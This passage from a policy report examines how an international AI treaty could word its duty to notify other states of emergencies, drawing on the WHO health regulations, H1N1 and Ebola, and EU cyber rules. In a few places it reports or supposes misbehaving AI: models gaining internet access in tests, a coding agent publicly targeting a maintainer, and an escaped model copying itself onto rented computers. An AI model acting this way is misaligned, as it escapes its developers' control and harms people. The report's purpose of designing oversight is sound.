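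The best reason to warn other states may have been the risk of a repeat, since other organizations could have been testing the same models with internet access. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from other developers' models in a simulated version of the test. By 29 July, this event was unlikely to become an emergency, but a similar one could still have happened in another country.

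None of the five phrases clearly covers that risk, because they all concern what this event has done or might do. A treaty could add a separate duty to report a near miss that reveals a danger to other states. Gomez and colleagues include a criterion of this kind, which triggers a lower-level alert. Their criteria also produced an alert rather than an escalation in an earlier case, when an AI coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its code.

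### Floods of reports

Critics of precautionary wording worry that it will overwhelm the recipient with reports. In Anthropic's search for further incidents, for example, a scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million for closer review. According to Anthropic, the review found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. If every flag had counted as an event that "may constitute" an emergency, the company would have sent about 2.3 million reports for each of the four incidents. The duty to notify therefore has to begin after a quick assessment rather than at the first automated flag.

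Too many reports would also weaken the argument for a low threshold. If the volume raised the harm of each needless notice from 1 to 5, the threshold that is best for the world would rise from 0.5% to 2.5%.

Article 8 of the health regulations lets a state consult the WHO in confidence if an event doesn't require notification, or if officials lack the information to answer the four questions. In the original text, a state "may" do this. As amended in 2024, according to the text published by the Council of the EU, a state "should" keep the WHO advised and consult "in a timely manner". "Should" is still weaker than the "shall" of a binding duty.

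Consultation would keep many doubtful events out of the formal system, but it could also weaken the trigger. Under the words "may constitute", doubt is a reason to notify, but Article 8 lets a government that lacks information consult instead. A hesitant government could choose to consult every time. An AI treaty could limit this by requiring a consultation to become a notification after 48 hours unless officials have ruled out an emergency.

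### Alarm and self-incrimination

Governments may also fear that a notice will cause panic, or that others will use it against them.

Confidentiality reduces the risk of panic but makes the warning less useful. The WHO treats what a state tells it as confidential, at least at first, and other countries can't prepare for an outbreak they haven't heard about. Under the IAEA convention, by contrast, the agency must immediately tell other states that it has received a notification, but the notifying state can supply the details in confidence. A similar arrangement for AI could let other governments learn that a dangerous model was no longer under its developer's control without learning the developer's name, provided they didn't need the name to protect themselves.

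Staged reports make it less likely that a government will incriminate itself by guessing wrong, because if its first notice reports only that something has happened, there is little the government might have to retract. Companies covered by NIS2 send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and normally a final report a month after that. Under the nuclear convention, states provide information "as then available", including the "assumed or established cause", and update it as the situation develops.

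A treaty could also let a state withdraw a mistaken notice without blame. In a related practice, international aviation rules require no-blame investigations of near misses, as Gomez and colleagues note. The treaty's protection should probably cover the notice itself and any honest mistakes in it, but not the conduct that caused the event. Otherwise a careless developer could escape liability by reporting first.

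These measures would narrow the gap between the notifier's interests and the world's without closing it. If they reduced the notifier's burden from 10 to 2, its threshold for notifying would fall from 50% to 10%. The burden would have to fall to 0.1 for the threshold to reach 0.5%. Promising technical help to states that notify would also lower the threshold, by raising L. If L rose from 20 to 100 and the burden stayed at 2, the threshold would be 2%.

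Deadlines raise a similar fairness problem. If a 15-day limit had run from the date of Anthropic's January incident, it would have expired about six months before the company found out. A notifier that discovers it has already missed its deadline has one more reason to stay silent, so the deadline should run from when it learns of the event. But the deadline would then never start for a developer that never reads its transcripts. The rule could also include a duty to search, such as requiring a developer that finds one incident to check similar tests within 30 days.

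Drafters also have to specify what the notifier must be aware of before the notification period starts. If it starts only when officials conclude that an event meets the trigger, they can delay notification by continuing to study the event. The health regulations prevent this in principle by limiting the assessment to 48 hours.

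## Whether officials read the same trigger alike

Deadlines and cautious wording are of limited use if officials in different countries reach different conclusions about the same event. Whether the world gets a warning then depends partly on where the event happens. Researchers have tested whether officials agree about disease outbreaks, using WHO's four questions in the International Health Regulations.

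### How Annex 2 works

Annex 2 of the 2005 regulations is a flow chart for deciding whether to notify. WHO's *Decision instrument for the assessment and notification of events* (2008) sorts events into three groups:

- A single case of smallpox, wild-type polio, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza. The state must notify WHO without asking anything further.
- An event involving cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, Ebola or another disease on a second list. Officials must put the event through the four questions, but may conclude that it needs no notification.
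- Any other event of potential international concern, including one with an unknown cause. Officials ask the same questions.

Officials answer four questions in a fixed order: whether the impact is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk of international spread, and whether there is a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions. Any two yeses oblige the state to notify, so officials can stop once they have two, or once they have answered no to the first three. If the event does not require notification, they must reassess it when they learn more.

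Suppose cholera returns to a district where it appears every rainy season. Officials might call the impact serious but the outbreak neither unusual nor likely to spread abroad. The decision then depends on the fourth question, and the state has to notify if a neighboring country is considering a ban on fish from the district.

The first group is a rule, and so is the requirement of two yes answers. But the questions depend on standards such as "serious" and "significant", so officials can disagree about the answers. They can also fail to apply the two-yes requirement.

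### Ten invented events

Each state has a national focal point, an office that handles urgent communication with WHO. For *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues sent ten invented events to 193 of these offices in late 2009, and 142 replied. Seven experts independently judged the same events, and a verdict counted only if at least five agreed.

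The experts thought that states should notify five of the ten events and didn't need to notify four others, and they couldn't agree on the last. A median of 82% of focal points agreed with the experts on the five events that called for notification (range 76% to 91%). For the four that didn't, the median was 51%, about what chance would produce.

The table shows what divided the focal points on five of the events.

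| Invented event | Experts' verdict | What focal points disagreed about |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia that has killed health workers | Notify | Whether the risk of international spread was significant |
| Ochratoxin A, a mold toxin, in wheat | Notify | The risks of international spread and trade restrictions |
| *Klebsiella* bacteria resistant to every antibiotic | Don't notify | Whether this was unusual |
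| A moderate increase in dengue | Don't notify | Whether this was serious |
| An outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease | No verdict | Whether a disease of animals was a serious threat to public health |

The question about international spread was badly worded and particularly divisive. For four of the five events that the experts considered notifiable, fewer than 60% of focal points gave the same answer. Yet at least 76% still agreed that states should notify those events, probably because two yeses were enough and other questions had already supplied two clear ones.

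It offered no such protection in borderline cases. Most focal points thought the resistant bacteria were serious, so the decision depended on whether they were also "unusual". An official could call another resistant strain expected because antibiotic resistance is increasing everywhere, or call this one unusual because resistance to every available drug was still rare at the time. When a trigger depends on a single contested word, officials who read the word differently will also disagree about whether they have to notify.

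Better training would probably help only somewhat. Focal points agreed more with the experts if they used Annex 2 more often or were in richer countries, but these two factors explained only 15% of the variation in agreement. The experts had no clear majority on 9 of the 36 answers to individual questions.

The survey can't show what governments would do in a real outbreak. Respondents had nothing to lose by ticking "notify", and may have thought it the more respectable answer. They read a short, finished description, whereas real officials get incomplete information over several days. The focal point may not be the office that makes the decision. Only four of the events needed no notification, so the 51% could be quite different with another four.

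### Overriding the count

Sixty-four percent of focal points broke the two-of-four rule at least once, meaning their decision about an event didn't match their own answers to the questions. This happened in 15% of all their decisions.

The survey also asked respondents for their personal opinion on each event, which allows a rough comparison between a rule and a standard applied by the same people to the same facts. Excluding a polio case that was automatically notifiable, respondents answered yes to two or more questions 71% of the time. They judged that the regulations required notification 66% of the time, and personally favored it 62% of the time. Strictly counting the yeses would therefore have produced the most notices, and relying on personal judgment the fewest. If the 71%, 66% and 15% figures all cover the same decisions, about two-thirds of the breaches were decisions not to notify.

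By the experts' standard, focal points did somewhat better by departing from the count. If they had always followed it, the typical focal point would have correctly left out only one of the four minor events instead of two, and would not have caught significantly more of the serious ones. They were treating the count as what Schauer calls a rule of thumb. That worked well in a survey where nobody had a reason to hide anything, but an official with a reason to stay silent could use the same freedom to ignore a second yes.

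Even the automatic list did not produce complete agreement. Agreement ranged from 76% to 91% on five events, including the polio case, so at least 9% of focal points, or about 13 countries, failed to give the only answer the regulations allow for polio. The survey form may have confused some of them, because they had to answer the four questions for polio too.

Every respondent used the same annex, so none of this is a controlled test of wording. The experiment with judges described earlier varied the wording but found no clear difference, and its legal question had little in common with an emergency. No known experiment has varied the wording of a notification trigger.

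A similar study for AI would be cheap to run. Researchers could give half the officials a closed list and the other half an open phrase, then ask everyone whether each of the same ten incidents requires notification. With about 40 officials in each group, they would have a good chance of detecting a difference as large as 50% versus 80% agreement on an incident. They would still need a panel of AI experts to supply the right answers, and those experts might agree less than the disease experts did because they have less shared experience of emergencies.

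### 175 real outbreaks

Officials who agree could all be making the same mistake. *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) tested accuracy by applying Annex 2 to 175 past events, such as the appearance of new pathogens and drug-resistant strains.

One investigator answered the four questions using only information that was available when each event occurred. Three experts then judged, with hindsight, whether the event had been serious or unusual, whether it had spread internationally, and whether it had led to travel or trade restrictions. If they agreed on at least two of these, the event counted as a real international concern. (This is a much lower bar than a declared emergency.)

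| | Annex 2 required notification | Annex 2 did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real international concern | 44 | 2 | 46 |
| No international concern | 80 | 49 | 129 |
| Total | 124 | 51 | 175 |

Sensitivity was 95.6% and specificity 38%. Just over a third of the notices would have been right.

Smaller tests had also found that Annex 2 catches nearly all important events, along with many unimportant ones. Baker and Fidler describe a British trial of a 2004 draft, which would have required notification of 12 of 30 events from a national disease bulletin, including every potential international emergency. Edelstein and colleagues cite a 2006 workshop where sensitivity was 100% and specificity 55%, though the test covered only ten events.

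The investigator's accuracy varied greatly across the four questions. The investigator's answer matched the experts' judgment in hindsight 96% of the time on travel and trade restrictions and 81% on international spread, but only 58% on whether the event was unusual and 50% on whether it was serious. This seems to conflict with the survey, in which respondents were so divided on international spread. One likely reason is that experts looking back can check whether a disease crossed a border, whereas whether an event was serious is still a matter of opinion years later. Another may be that few of the events led to restrictions, in which case answering no would usually have been correct.

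Edelstein and colleagues suggest that WHO should define "serious" and "unusual" more tightly if it ever needs fewer false alarms. They would keep some flexibility because, although it causes false alarms, it also lets Annex 2 cover unforeseen threats.

This design has different limitations from the survey. With only one investigator, it can't show whether officials would agree with each other. It covers only infectious diseases, so it provides little evidence about chemical or radiation accidents, which are more like an AI emergency because officials rarely see them. The investigator also applied the count strictly, which the survey suggests many officials would not do.

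Counting the 80 extra notices as mistakes somewhat overstates Annex 2's inaccuracy. The regulations require notice of events that "may constitute" an emergency, and an event that never became one may still have met that test at the time.

### When real emergencies are rare

In this sample, 26% of events were a real concern. The share is probably far lower among all the events a duty officer sees, and the positive predictive value depends heavily on that share.

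If 10 of 1,000 events were real emergencies, then at the sensitivity and specificity that Edelstein and colleagues found, Annex 2 would require notification of nine or ten of them, but also of about 614 of the other 990 events. Only about 1.5% of the notices would concern real emergencies. The table gives the same calculation for other shares of real emergencies, and for a hypothetical trigger with a specificity of 95%.

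| Share of events that are real emergencies | Notices that are right, at 38% specificity | Notices that are right, at 95% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 26% (the sample) | 35% | 87% |
| 10% | 15% | 68% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 2% |

If 1% of events are real emergencies, specificity would have to be about 99% for half the notices to be correct, and no rewording of "serious" is likely to raise it that high.

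Officials can make a larger share of their notices correct by sorting events before they apply the trigger. In slides on early detection, WHO (2023) reports that in an average month it detects about 1,000 relevant signals, which lead to 35 new events and 5 rapid risk assessments. For illustration, suppose those five are the events that really matter and the error rates stay the same. If officials applied Annex 2 to all 1,000 signals, fewer than 1% of their notices would be right, compared with about 20% if they applied it only to the 35 events. However, sorting can also discard a real emergency before officials apply the trigger to it.

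### Why false alarms were tolerable

Haustein et al. and Edelstein et al. both consider the low specificity acceptable as long as few notices arrive. Missing a real emergency could be disastrous, whereas a needless notice takes up some staff time.

Notices that are right 1.5% of the time would, on average, be worth sending under the previous section's invented figures, which put the break-even rate at 0.5%. They would do more harm than good if a flood of reports raised that rate to 2.5%.

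States have sent few formal notifications. Li and Li (2019), in *Public health event communication under the International Health Regulations (2005)*, searched the email archive of WHO's Western Pacific office and found 89 between September 2006 and January 2017. The regulations bind 27 states in the region, so each sent about one every three years on average. More than a third of the notifications concerned the 2009 influenza pandemic.

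If all 196 states sent one needless notice a month, WHO would receive 196 a month, more than five times its current monthly number of new events. Reports might not stay rare under an AI treaty that borrowed the wording of Annex 2, especially if AI agents did much of the monitoring and drafting.

### Officials who knew but did not report

Low volume has a less comfortable explanation, which is that governments weren't reporting much of what they should. In WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2009), staff reviewed 684 events from the regulations' first 18 months. A national focal point was the first source for 133 of them, or 19%, and other government sources for another 9%. Only 14 reports, 2% of all the events, were identified as formal notifications. WHO concluded that focal points were "not yet a major source of early information". (Its database was not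 designed for this purpose, and 95 of the 133 reports did not specify what kind of report they were.)

Focal points recognized most notifiable events on paper, but WHO usually learned of real ones from other sources. Hardiman (2012), in *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*, wrote that the focal points' main role had been to provide accurate official information about events WHO had first noticed through informal sources such as the media.

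Their record later improved, though unevenly. WHO (2022) reported that between 2007 and 2020, focal points and national governments were the first source for an average of 43% of confirmed events each year. In 2020 the share was 82% in Europe, 74% in the Americas and 19% in Africa. The African figure is hard to compare because focal points there often report through WHO's country offices, and the database then lists WHO as the source. The pandemic also made 2020 an unusual year.

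Researchers disagree about how much the wording is to blame. Haustein and colleagues think Annex 2 itself is unlikely to be the problem, and instead suspect weak surveillance, poor communication within governments, and political and economic worries. Anema, Druyts and colleagues (2012), in *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations*, suggest that the annex's deliberate vagueness may have led to too few reports by giving governments more discretion to stay silent, though many people had expected it to cause too many.

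The two explanations are compatible. The focal points in the survey leaned toward notifying, so vague wording alone didn't make them reluctant to notify. But in the study by Anema and colleagues, 40% of focal points needed clearance from two or three people or offices before they could notify WHO, and vague wording gives each of those people or offices another chance to refuse.

*A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences* (Packer, Halabi and colleagues, 2021) found much the same obstacles among 121 focal points questioned shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic. Asked what affected their ability to notify WHO in time, 53% cited concern about how WHO would use the information, 41% a lack of authority to notify, and 40% possible damage to their country's image. Only 5% said they had ever decided not to notify WHO of a potential emergency. That is probably an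 underestimate, because it relies on officials admitting it, and a minister can block a notice without the focal point deciding anything.

Nobody can yet measure how well the trigger works in daily use, because governments rarely record the decisions needed to assess it. Talwar and Kirk (2026) examined 951 events reported to Australia's focal point in *Description of events reported to the Australian National Focal Point, 2014–2023*, but the data they received didn't show which ones Australia had passed on to WHO, or why. An AI treaty could require each government to keep a dated record of every event it assessed, its answers to the treaty's questions and the name of whoever made the decision. Reviewers could then estimate how many events the trigger had missed, which they can't do from notifications alone.

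The recipient of AI notifications would also need other sources of information. *Global public health intelligence* describes how WHO scans online news, social media and official websites for signs of outbreaks, which partly makes up for governments that don't report them. Similar scanning would probably miss a model that had quietly copied itself onto rented computers.

Clearer wording could still help the official who wants to report. In Anema and colleagues' survey, 68% of focal points said that more case scenarios for training would make Annex 2 easier to use, and 50% wanted numerical thresholds for particular diseases. Anema and colleagues argue that published cases could also support focal points in disputes within their own governments. Without such cases, a duty officer who thinks an escaped model is "significant" has only an opinion against a minister's. If the treaty's guidance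 includes an almost identical case marked "notify", the minister has to explain why this one is different.

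## The 2009 H1N1 alert and the charge of over-alerting

Most complaints about disease reporting have been that governments told WHO too little. After the 2009 H1N1 influenza ("swine flu"), critics instead accused WHO of raising the alarm over a mild disease and leading governments to waste money on vaccines. The dispute was about WHO's own declarations, so it is only indirect evidence on how to word a state's duty to notify. But a government deciding whether to notify will think about what its notice could set off, and in 2009 WHO's pandemic declaration activated vaccine contracts in several countries.

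### Two questions on one afternoon

By 6 April 2009, a respiratory illness had affected 444 of the roughly 2,600 people in La Gloria, a pig-farming community in Mexico. WHO's regional office for the Americas noticed local media reports and asked Mexico about them on 12 April. Mexico's focal point applied Annex 2 and replied that the outbreak might be an international emergency. On 23 April, laboratories in Canada and the United States confirmed that patients in Mexico and two children in California had the same new virus.

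WHO then had to decide under the health regulations whether the outbreak was a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), which is an open standard. Under its separate influenza guidance, it also had to decide which of six phases the world had reached. The guidance defined the upper phases by how far the virus had spread.

| | PHEIC | Phase 6 (pandemic) |
|---|---|---|
| Date declared | 25 April 2009 | 11 June 2009 |
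| Source | Binding health regulations | WHO guidance |
| Test | An "extraordinary event" that puts other states at risk through international spread and may require a coordinated response | Sustained community outbreaks in at least two countries in one WHO region and one country in another |
| Does severity count? | It can | No |

An Emergency Committee of outside experts met by telephone on 25 April to advise on both questions. The experts agreed that a PHEIC was under way but wanted more information before moving beyond phase 3. Margaret Chan, WHO's Director-General, declared the PHEIC that day, the first under the regulations. A review committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine, described the meeting in its 2011 report to WHO.

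She raised the phase to 4 on 27 April, to 5 on 29 April and to 6 on 11 June, by which time more than 70 countries had reported over 26,000 confirmed cases. The alert under the open standard therefore came nearly seven weeks before the pandemic declaration under the numerical test.

### What phase 6 measured, and what depended on it

Phase 6 did not indicate how ill people became. Keiji Fukuda, who led WHO's work on the outbreak, told journalists shortly before the declaration that moving to phase 6 would not mean the disease had become more severe. On 11 June, Chan said that she expected the pandemic to be of "moderate severity", at least in its early days, and that the overwhelming majority of patients had mild symptoms.

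Governments had nevertheless tied expensive decisions to the phases. *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (Flynn, 2010), a report to the Council of Europe, describes "sleeping contracts" between several European countries and vaccine manufacturers, which took effect when WHO declared a pandemic. WHO examined 119 national influenza plans and found that 68% followed its phases. Some governments started emergency measures before they had any cases. The Fineberg committee heard that countries the virus reached early thought the declarations came too late, while some that it reached later thought they were premature.

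WHO's guidance recommended the same actions at phases 5 and 6, so the move to phase 6 changed little in WHO's advice to countries, even though it activated the vaccine contracts. Phase 6 was over-inclusive as a trigger for buying vaccine because it covered any new influenza that spread widely enough, however mild.

Adding a severity test would have been difficult. The United States already had a five-category index based on the share of infected people who died, from below 0.1% to above 2%. WHO considered a similar index in 2008 but decided that severity would vary too much between countries. A severity test would also have been hard to apply in time. In an early study of 899 hospital patients in Mexico, 58 became critically ill and 41% of those died, or about 24 people. Nobody knew how many others had caught the virus without needing a hospital. Those 24 deaths would mean a fatality rate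 of 2.4%, in the top category of the American index, if 1,000 people had been infected, but only 0.024%, in the bottom category, if 100,000 had been.

Governments couldn't wait for the answer, because the first vaccines took about 20 weeks to produce. Spread was a poor measure of how much vaccine a country needed, but officials could observe it before they had to place an order.

### Did WHO change the definition?

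Flynn's report repeated a claim by some experts that WHO had made the declaration possible in May 2009 by removing severity from its description of the phases as a precondition for the highest level. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly endorsed the report's conclusions on 24 June 2010. Its resolution found "overwhelming evidence" that WHO had "vastly overrated" the seriousness of the pandemic (quoted in PACE, 2010). It passed with 60 of 62 votes, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *WHO flu misconduct debate polarising as independent review advances* (2010).

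Since 2003, WHO's web page on pandemic preparedness had said that a pandemic causes epidemics worldwide "with enormous numbers of deaths and illness". WHO removed that phrase on 4 May 2009, after a question from a CNN reporter. It denied changing any definition and later said that the sentence had been a description.

Doshi, in *The elusive definition of pandemic influenza*, argues that both sides were partly right. WHO could not have changed its formal definition of pandemic influenza because it had never had one. It declared the pandemic by applying the criteria for phase 6, which did not include the phrase about enormous numbers of deaths. The charge that WHO removed a severity precondition therefore seems wrong. However, the old wording had been at the top of the page for six years and matched how WHO described pandemics elsewhere, so readers had good reason to treat it as a definition.

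The actual criteria had changed in another way. WHO's 2005 guidelines required a new subtype of influenza virus, while the 2009 version also accepted a new "reassortant", a virus that combines genes from different influenza viruses. H1N1 viruses had been circulating among people for decades, and Doshi notes that the 2009 virus would not have counted under the 2005 guidelines. In *There was also no new subtype*, a letter to the medical journal BMJ, Law (2010) made a similar point and warned that many seasonal viruses could now qualify as pandemic ones.

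There is no sign that WHO made this change with the 2009 outbreak in mind. In *WHO Director-General replies to the BMJ* (2010), Chan wrote that WHO had finalized the plan in February 2009, after two years of consultation and before anyone had identified the new virus. But WHO published the plan on 25 April, the day it declared the PHEIC, and edited the web page nine days later. The Fineberg committee accepted that WHO edited the page to make its descriptions more consistent, but criticized it for doing so without notice or explanation.

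Part of the argument was about what "pandemic" should mean. *Issues around the definitions and severity of pandemic influenza*, a comment from ECDC, the EU's disease control agency, cites a standard dictionary of epidemiology, which defines a pandemic by its wide geographical spread and usually large number of cases. The 2009 outbreak easily meets that definition. Doshi replies that the label has to imply severity, since otherwise there would be little reason to plan for pandemics separately from ordinary influenza. The Fineberg committee preferred to define a pandemic by spread alone and measure severity separately. That seems more workable, because severity becomes clear later than spread and varies by country. But it works only if governments don't base their purchases on the definition alone.

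### Secret advisers and commercial interests

The second accusation was about motive. In June 2010, the BMJ published an investigation of ties between drug companies and experts who had advised WHO. According to Healio (2010), the article and an accompanying editorial implied that these ties might have shaped WHO's recommendations. Chan replied that commercial interests had not entered her decisions "for one second".

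WHO had made the suspicion worse by keeping the names of its Emergency Committee members secret until the pandemic was over. It said it wanted to protect them from outside pressure. When it published the names in August 2010, it also disclosed that five members and an adviser had declared potential conflicts of interest, none of which it had judged serious enough to exclude anyone.

The Fineberg committee found "no evidence of malfeasance" and no evidence that companies had influenced or tried to influence WHO's decisions, but it thought WHO should have named the advisers from the start and managed their conflicts of interest better. These findings deserve considerable weight because the reviewers had full access to WHO's internal documents. The reviewers were not complete outsiders, though, since Chan had proposed the review and WHO supplied its staff. A search of documents and interviews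 could also miss the subtler influence that Doshi worries about, in which experts who work closely with industry come to share its view of which threats matter.

The timing is separate evidence against the accusation. The committee found that WHO waited until spread in several regions was undeniable. WHO would have had little reason to wait that long if it had wanted to activate vaccine contracts quickly.

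### Whether the alert was excessive

By August 2010, laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths from pandemic H1N1. This count included only people who had tested positive, but it made the pandemic look trivial next to WHO's estimate at the time of 250,000 to 500,000 deaths a year from seasonal influenza, which also included people nobody had tested.

In 2012, a team led by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that the virus had killed about 284,500 people in its first year, with a range of 151,700 to 575,400. That is about 15 times the confirmed count and similar to the toll of seasonal influenza. But about 80% of the victims were under 65, whereas seasonal influenza mostly kills older people. In the United States, the risk of death was seven times higher for children and 12 times higher for working-age adults than in a typical season.

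The pandemic was therefore much worse than the confirmed deaths suggested, but much milder than many experts had feared. In August 2009, advisers to the US president described a possible scenario in which 30,000 to 90,000 Americans would die. The midpoint of that range was about five times the later estimate of American deaths.

Given these figures, it is hard to call the April declaration excessive. A new virus was spreading between countries and killing young adults, and nobody could yet say how many. The charge fits the vaccine purchases better, though the phase 6 label was only one cause of the surplus. Some governments had ordered two doses per person before trials showed that one was usually enough, and by the time supplies were plentiful the public had lost interest. Many poorer countries had little or no vaccine throughout the pandemic.

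The 2009 alert is weak evidence against vague, precautionary wording, although people often cite it as a warning. WHO made the April declaration under the vague test, and it drew far less criticism than the one in June. Much of the anger was about phase 6, whose precise test measured spread, while the public and the governments buying vaccine cared mostly about severity.

This doesn't show that open standards attract fewer complaints. The PHEIC declaration activated no vaccine contracts, so critics had less reason to attack it, whatever its wording. WHO also used the standard sparingly. By 2011 it had declared a PHEIC only for H1N1, although the Fineberg committee thought several other events could have qualified, such as the 2010 cholera outbreak in Haiti.

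### Whether clear criteria protected WHO

Chan's main defense was that WHO had based its decisions on "clearly defined virological and epidemiological criteria", which she said were "hard to bend", whatever the motive. If she was right, drafters have a reason to prefer a bright-line rule even if it measures the wrong thing, because it protects the people applying it from pressure.

The move to phase 5 supports Chan. She consulted only three of the committee's officers, who agreed that the virus had technically met the criterion already, so they had little left to decide. The reviewers could also check her decisions against the criteria. If phase 6 had meant "a sufficiently serious spread of influenza", they would have found it much harder to tell a corrupt declaration from an honest one.

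But governments could still apply pressure, as they did over the move to phase 6. John Mackenzie, who chaired the Emergency Committee, told the reviewers that several countries had made "quite an impassioned plea" in May against moving to phase 6 without good evidence of sustained transmission elsewhere. He recalled wanting to be "absolutely certain", because the move had so many ramifications. Eight of the committee's 15 members and one adviser answered the reviewers' questions. Some of them thought WHO had delayed the declaration too long, and none thought it premature.

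This delay was possible because the test was less precise than it looked. The number of countries and regions was fixed, but somebody had to decide when an outbreak was "sustained" and "community-level", and how much proof to require. If anyone bent the criteria, it was probably to delay declaring a pandemic, not to declare one early as WHO's critics alleged.

Clear criteria also can't prevent pressure on the people who write them. Doshi points out that the criteria Chan called hard to bend had changed since 2005. Following a rule is a good defense against an accusation of bad faith, but not against the complaint that the rule was bad.

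### Looser phases and a late alarm

The Fineberg committee recommended using fewer phases and separating the global description of a pandemic from each country's decisions about what to do. WHO largely adopted this in its 2013 interim guidance, which replaced the six phases with four and no longer tied them to national action. Countries were to rely on their own risk assessments instead. The final version in 2017 kept this approach.

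In March 2014, Guinea reported an outbreak of Ebola. WHO did not declare a PHEIC until 8 August, when nearly 1,000 people had died. Internal documents that the Associated Press obtained in 2015 showed officials worrying that a declaration could anger the affected countries, damage their economies or interfere with the pilgrimage to Mecca. Commentators have often suggested that the criticism over H1N1 had made WHO too cautious. This is plausible, partly because Chan was still in charge, but no known document shows a WHO official giving that criticism as a reason for waiting.

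These worries are much like those of the countries that had argued against phase 6. In both cases, people hesitated to describe the situation because of what others might do in response.

COVID-19 showed the opposite danger, that governments may be slow to act on an alert. WHO declared a PHEIC on 30 January 2020, but many governments took strong measures only in March, around the time that Chan's successor, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, called the outbreak a pandemic. Unlike the PHEIC, that word had no legal effect under the regulations, but governments could easily treat the PHEIC as a matter for WHO. Governments can more easily ignore an alert that sets off no response, though such an alert may also be easier to issue.

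In 2024, states amended the regulations to add a higher tier, the "pandemic emergency". The amendments took effect for most of them in September 2025. A pandemic emergency is a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that meets all of these conditions:

- It is spreading widely to and within several states, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is exceeding the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
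- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action.

The new tier reintroduces severity by considering the effect on hospitals and society. It is also a standard, with no fixed number of countries or regions. Whether H1N1 would have qualified in June 2009 is debatable. It was spreading widely, but hospitals in most countries were coping, so the answer would have depended on the meaning of "high risk" at a time when experts still disagreed about how bad the pandemic would become. WHO could therefore face much the same dispute again, although critics couldn't say that the test ignored severity.

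Negotiators also discussed a lower tier, an "early action alert", but left it out. The amendments therefore let WHO signal that an emergency has become worse, but give it no formal way to express concern before declaring one.

The new tier may also bring back some of the old difficulty. Under the pandemic agreement that states adopted in 2025, participating manufacturers would give WHO access to 20% of their production of relevant vaccines, tests and treatments during a pandemic emergency. The purpose is good, but the supply of vaccine would again depend partly on whether WHO had declared an emergency of that kind.

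### Keeping an AI alert apart from the response

An AI treaty could repeat the mistake by making a single alert trigger every response at once. The earlier example, in which a warning was worth sending if the chance of a real emergency was above 0.5%, shows why this works badly. Suppose the treaty also required every country to suspend use of the AI model involved, and that the suspension would cost 99 and avoid a further loss of 300 (both figures are invented).

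| Measure | Cost | Loss avoided if the emergency is real | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 1 | 200 | 0.5% |
| Suspension only | 99 | 300 | 33% |
| Both together | 100 | 500 | 20% |

If a single trigger sets off both the warning and the suspension, the best threshold is a 20% chance of a real emergency. The escaped model, at 3.6%, would then not lead to a warning, even though one is justified. An event at 25% would lead to a suspension that isn't justified. With separate triggers, officials could avoid both mistakes.

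A package would also make governments less willing to notify. In that example, the notifying government bore a burden of 10 to gain 20 from a timely warning. If notifying also automatically suspended its leading company's model, raising the burden to 30 while the gain stayed at 20, the government would prefer to stay silent even when it was certain of an emergency.

Even with this separation, an alert should lead to some action, as COVID-19 showed. A treaty could attach simple, reversible measures to the notice itself, such as asking cloud companies to look for copies of the escaped model. Suspending a widely used model or closing a network would need a separate decision with its own test. Because a model can copy itself much faster than influenza spreads, the treaty should also set a deadline for that decision, perhaps of a few hours.

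Drafters can't fully control the consequences that others attach to an alert. The health regulations didn't require the sleeping contracts, which were agreements between governments and manufacturers. An insurer could likewise write a policy that stops covering an AI company once an international body declares an emergency, or a government could pass a law that bans the company's products from that moment. The international body could partly remedy this by publishing separate ratings of how far a problem has spread, how much harm it is doing and how certain the evidence is. An insurer or a government could then tie its response to the most relevant rating. In 2009, the phase was the only rating that vaccine contracts could easily refer to.

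## Combining rules and standards in one trigger

Drafters still have to word the alert even if they keep it separate from the response. They can use a hybrid trigger, which contains both a rule and a standard, as Annex 2 of the health regulations does. The table shows the main ways to combine the two, with invented wording for AI triggers.

| Combination | Example | Problem it reduces | Problem that remains |
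|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic list plus a catch-all clause | Report any model that copies itself outside its developer's control, and any other AI event that may seriously harm another state | A closed list misses events nobody thought of | Officials can read the catch-all clause narrowly |
| Number that creates a presumption | Report any AI event with over 50 casualties, unless no other country is at risk | A number covers some harmless events | Somebody has to judge the state's excuse |
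| Several numbers, any one of which is enough | Report after 50 casualties, $1 billion of damage, or harm in three countries | People can stay below a single number | There are more false alarms |
| Standard plus guidance | Report "significant harm", as illustrated by twenty published cases | Officials don't know what the standard covers | A new event may resemble none of the cases |
| Tiers with different deadlines | Send a short warning within 24 hours and a full report within a month | One deadline is too late for a warning or too early for a full report | Officials may never finish the later reports |

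The effect of a presumption depends largely on when the state has to make its case. If officials can decide privately that no other country is at risk and then send nothing, the clause is hardly stricter than an open standard. If they have to notify first and can withdraw the notice later, other governments at least learn of the event. Drafters can then also set the numerical threshold lower, because a needless notice is easy to undo.

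### Cloud outages and stolen secrets

NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, requires companies to report "significant" incidents. For cloud companies, data centers, search engines, social networks and some other digital businesses, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) turns that word into a set of alternatives. An incident is significant if it meets any one of them, including:

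- It has caused, or could cause, a direct financial loss to the company of more than €500,000 or 5% of its annual turnover, whichever is lower.
- It has caused, or could cause, a death or "considerable damage" to somebody's health.
- It has led, or could lead, to the theft of the company's trade secrets.
- Somebody has gained unauthorized access, apparently with malicious intent, that could severely disrupt the company's operations.
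- It exceeds a limit for that type of service, such as a cloud service being completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes.

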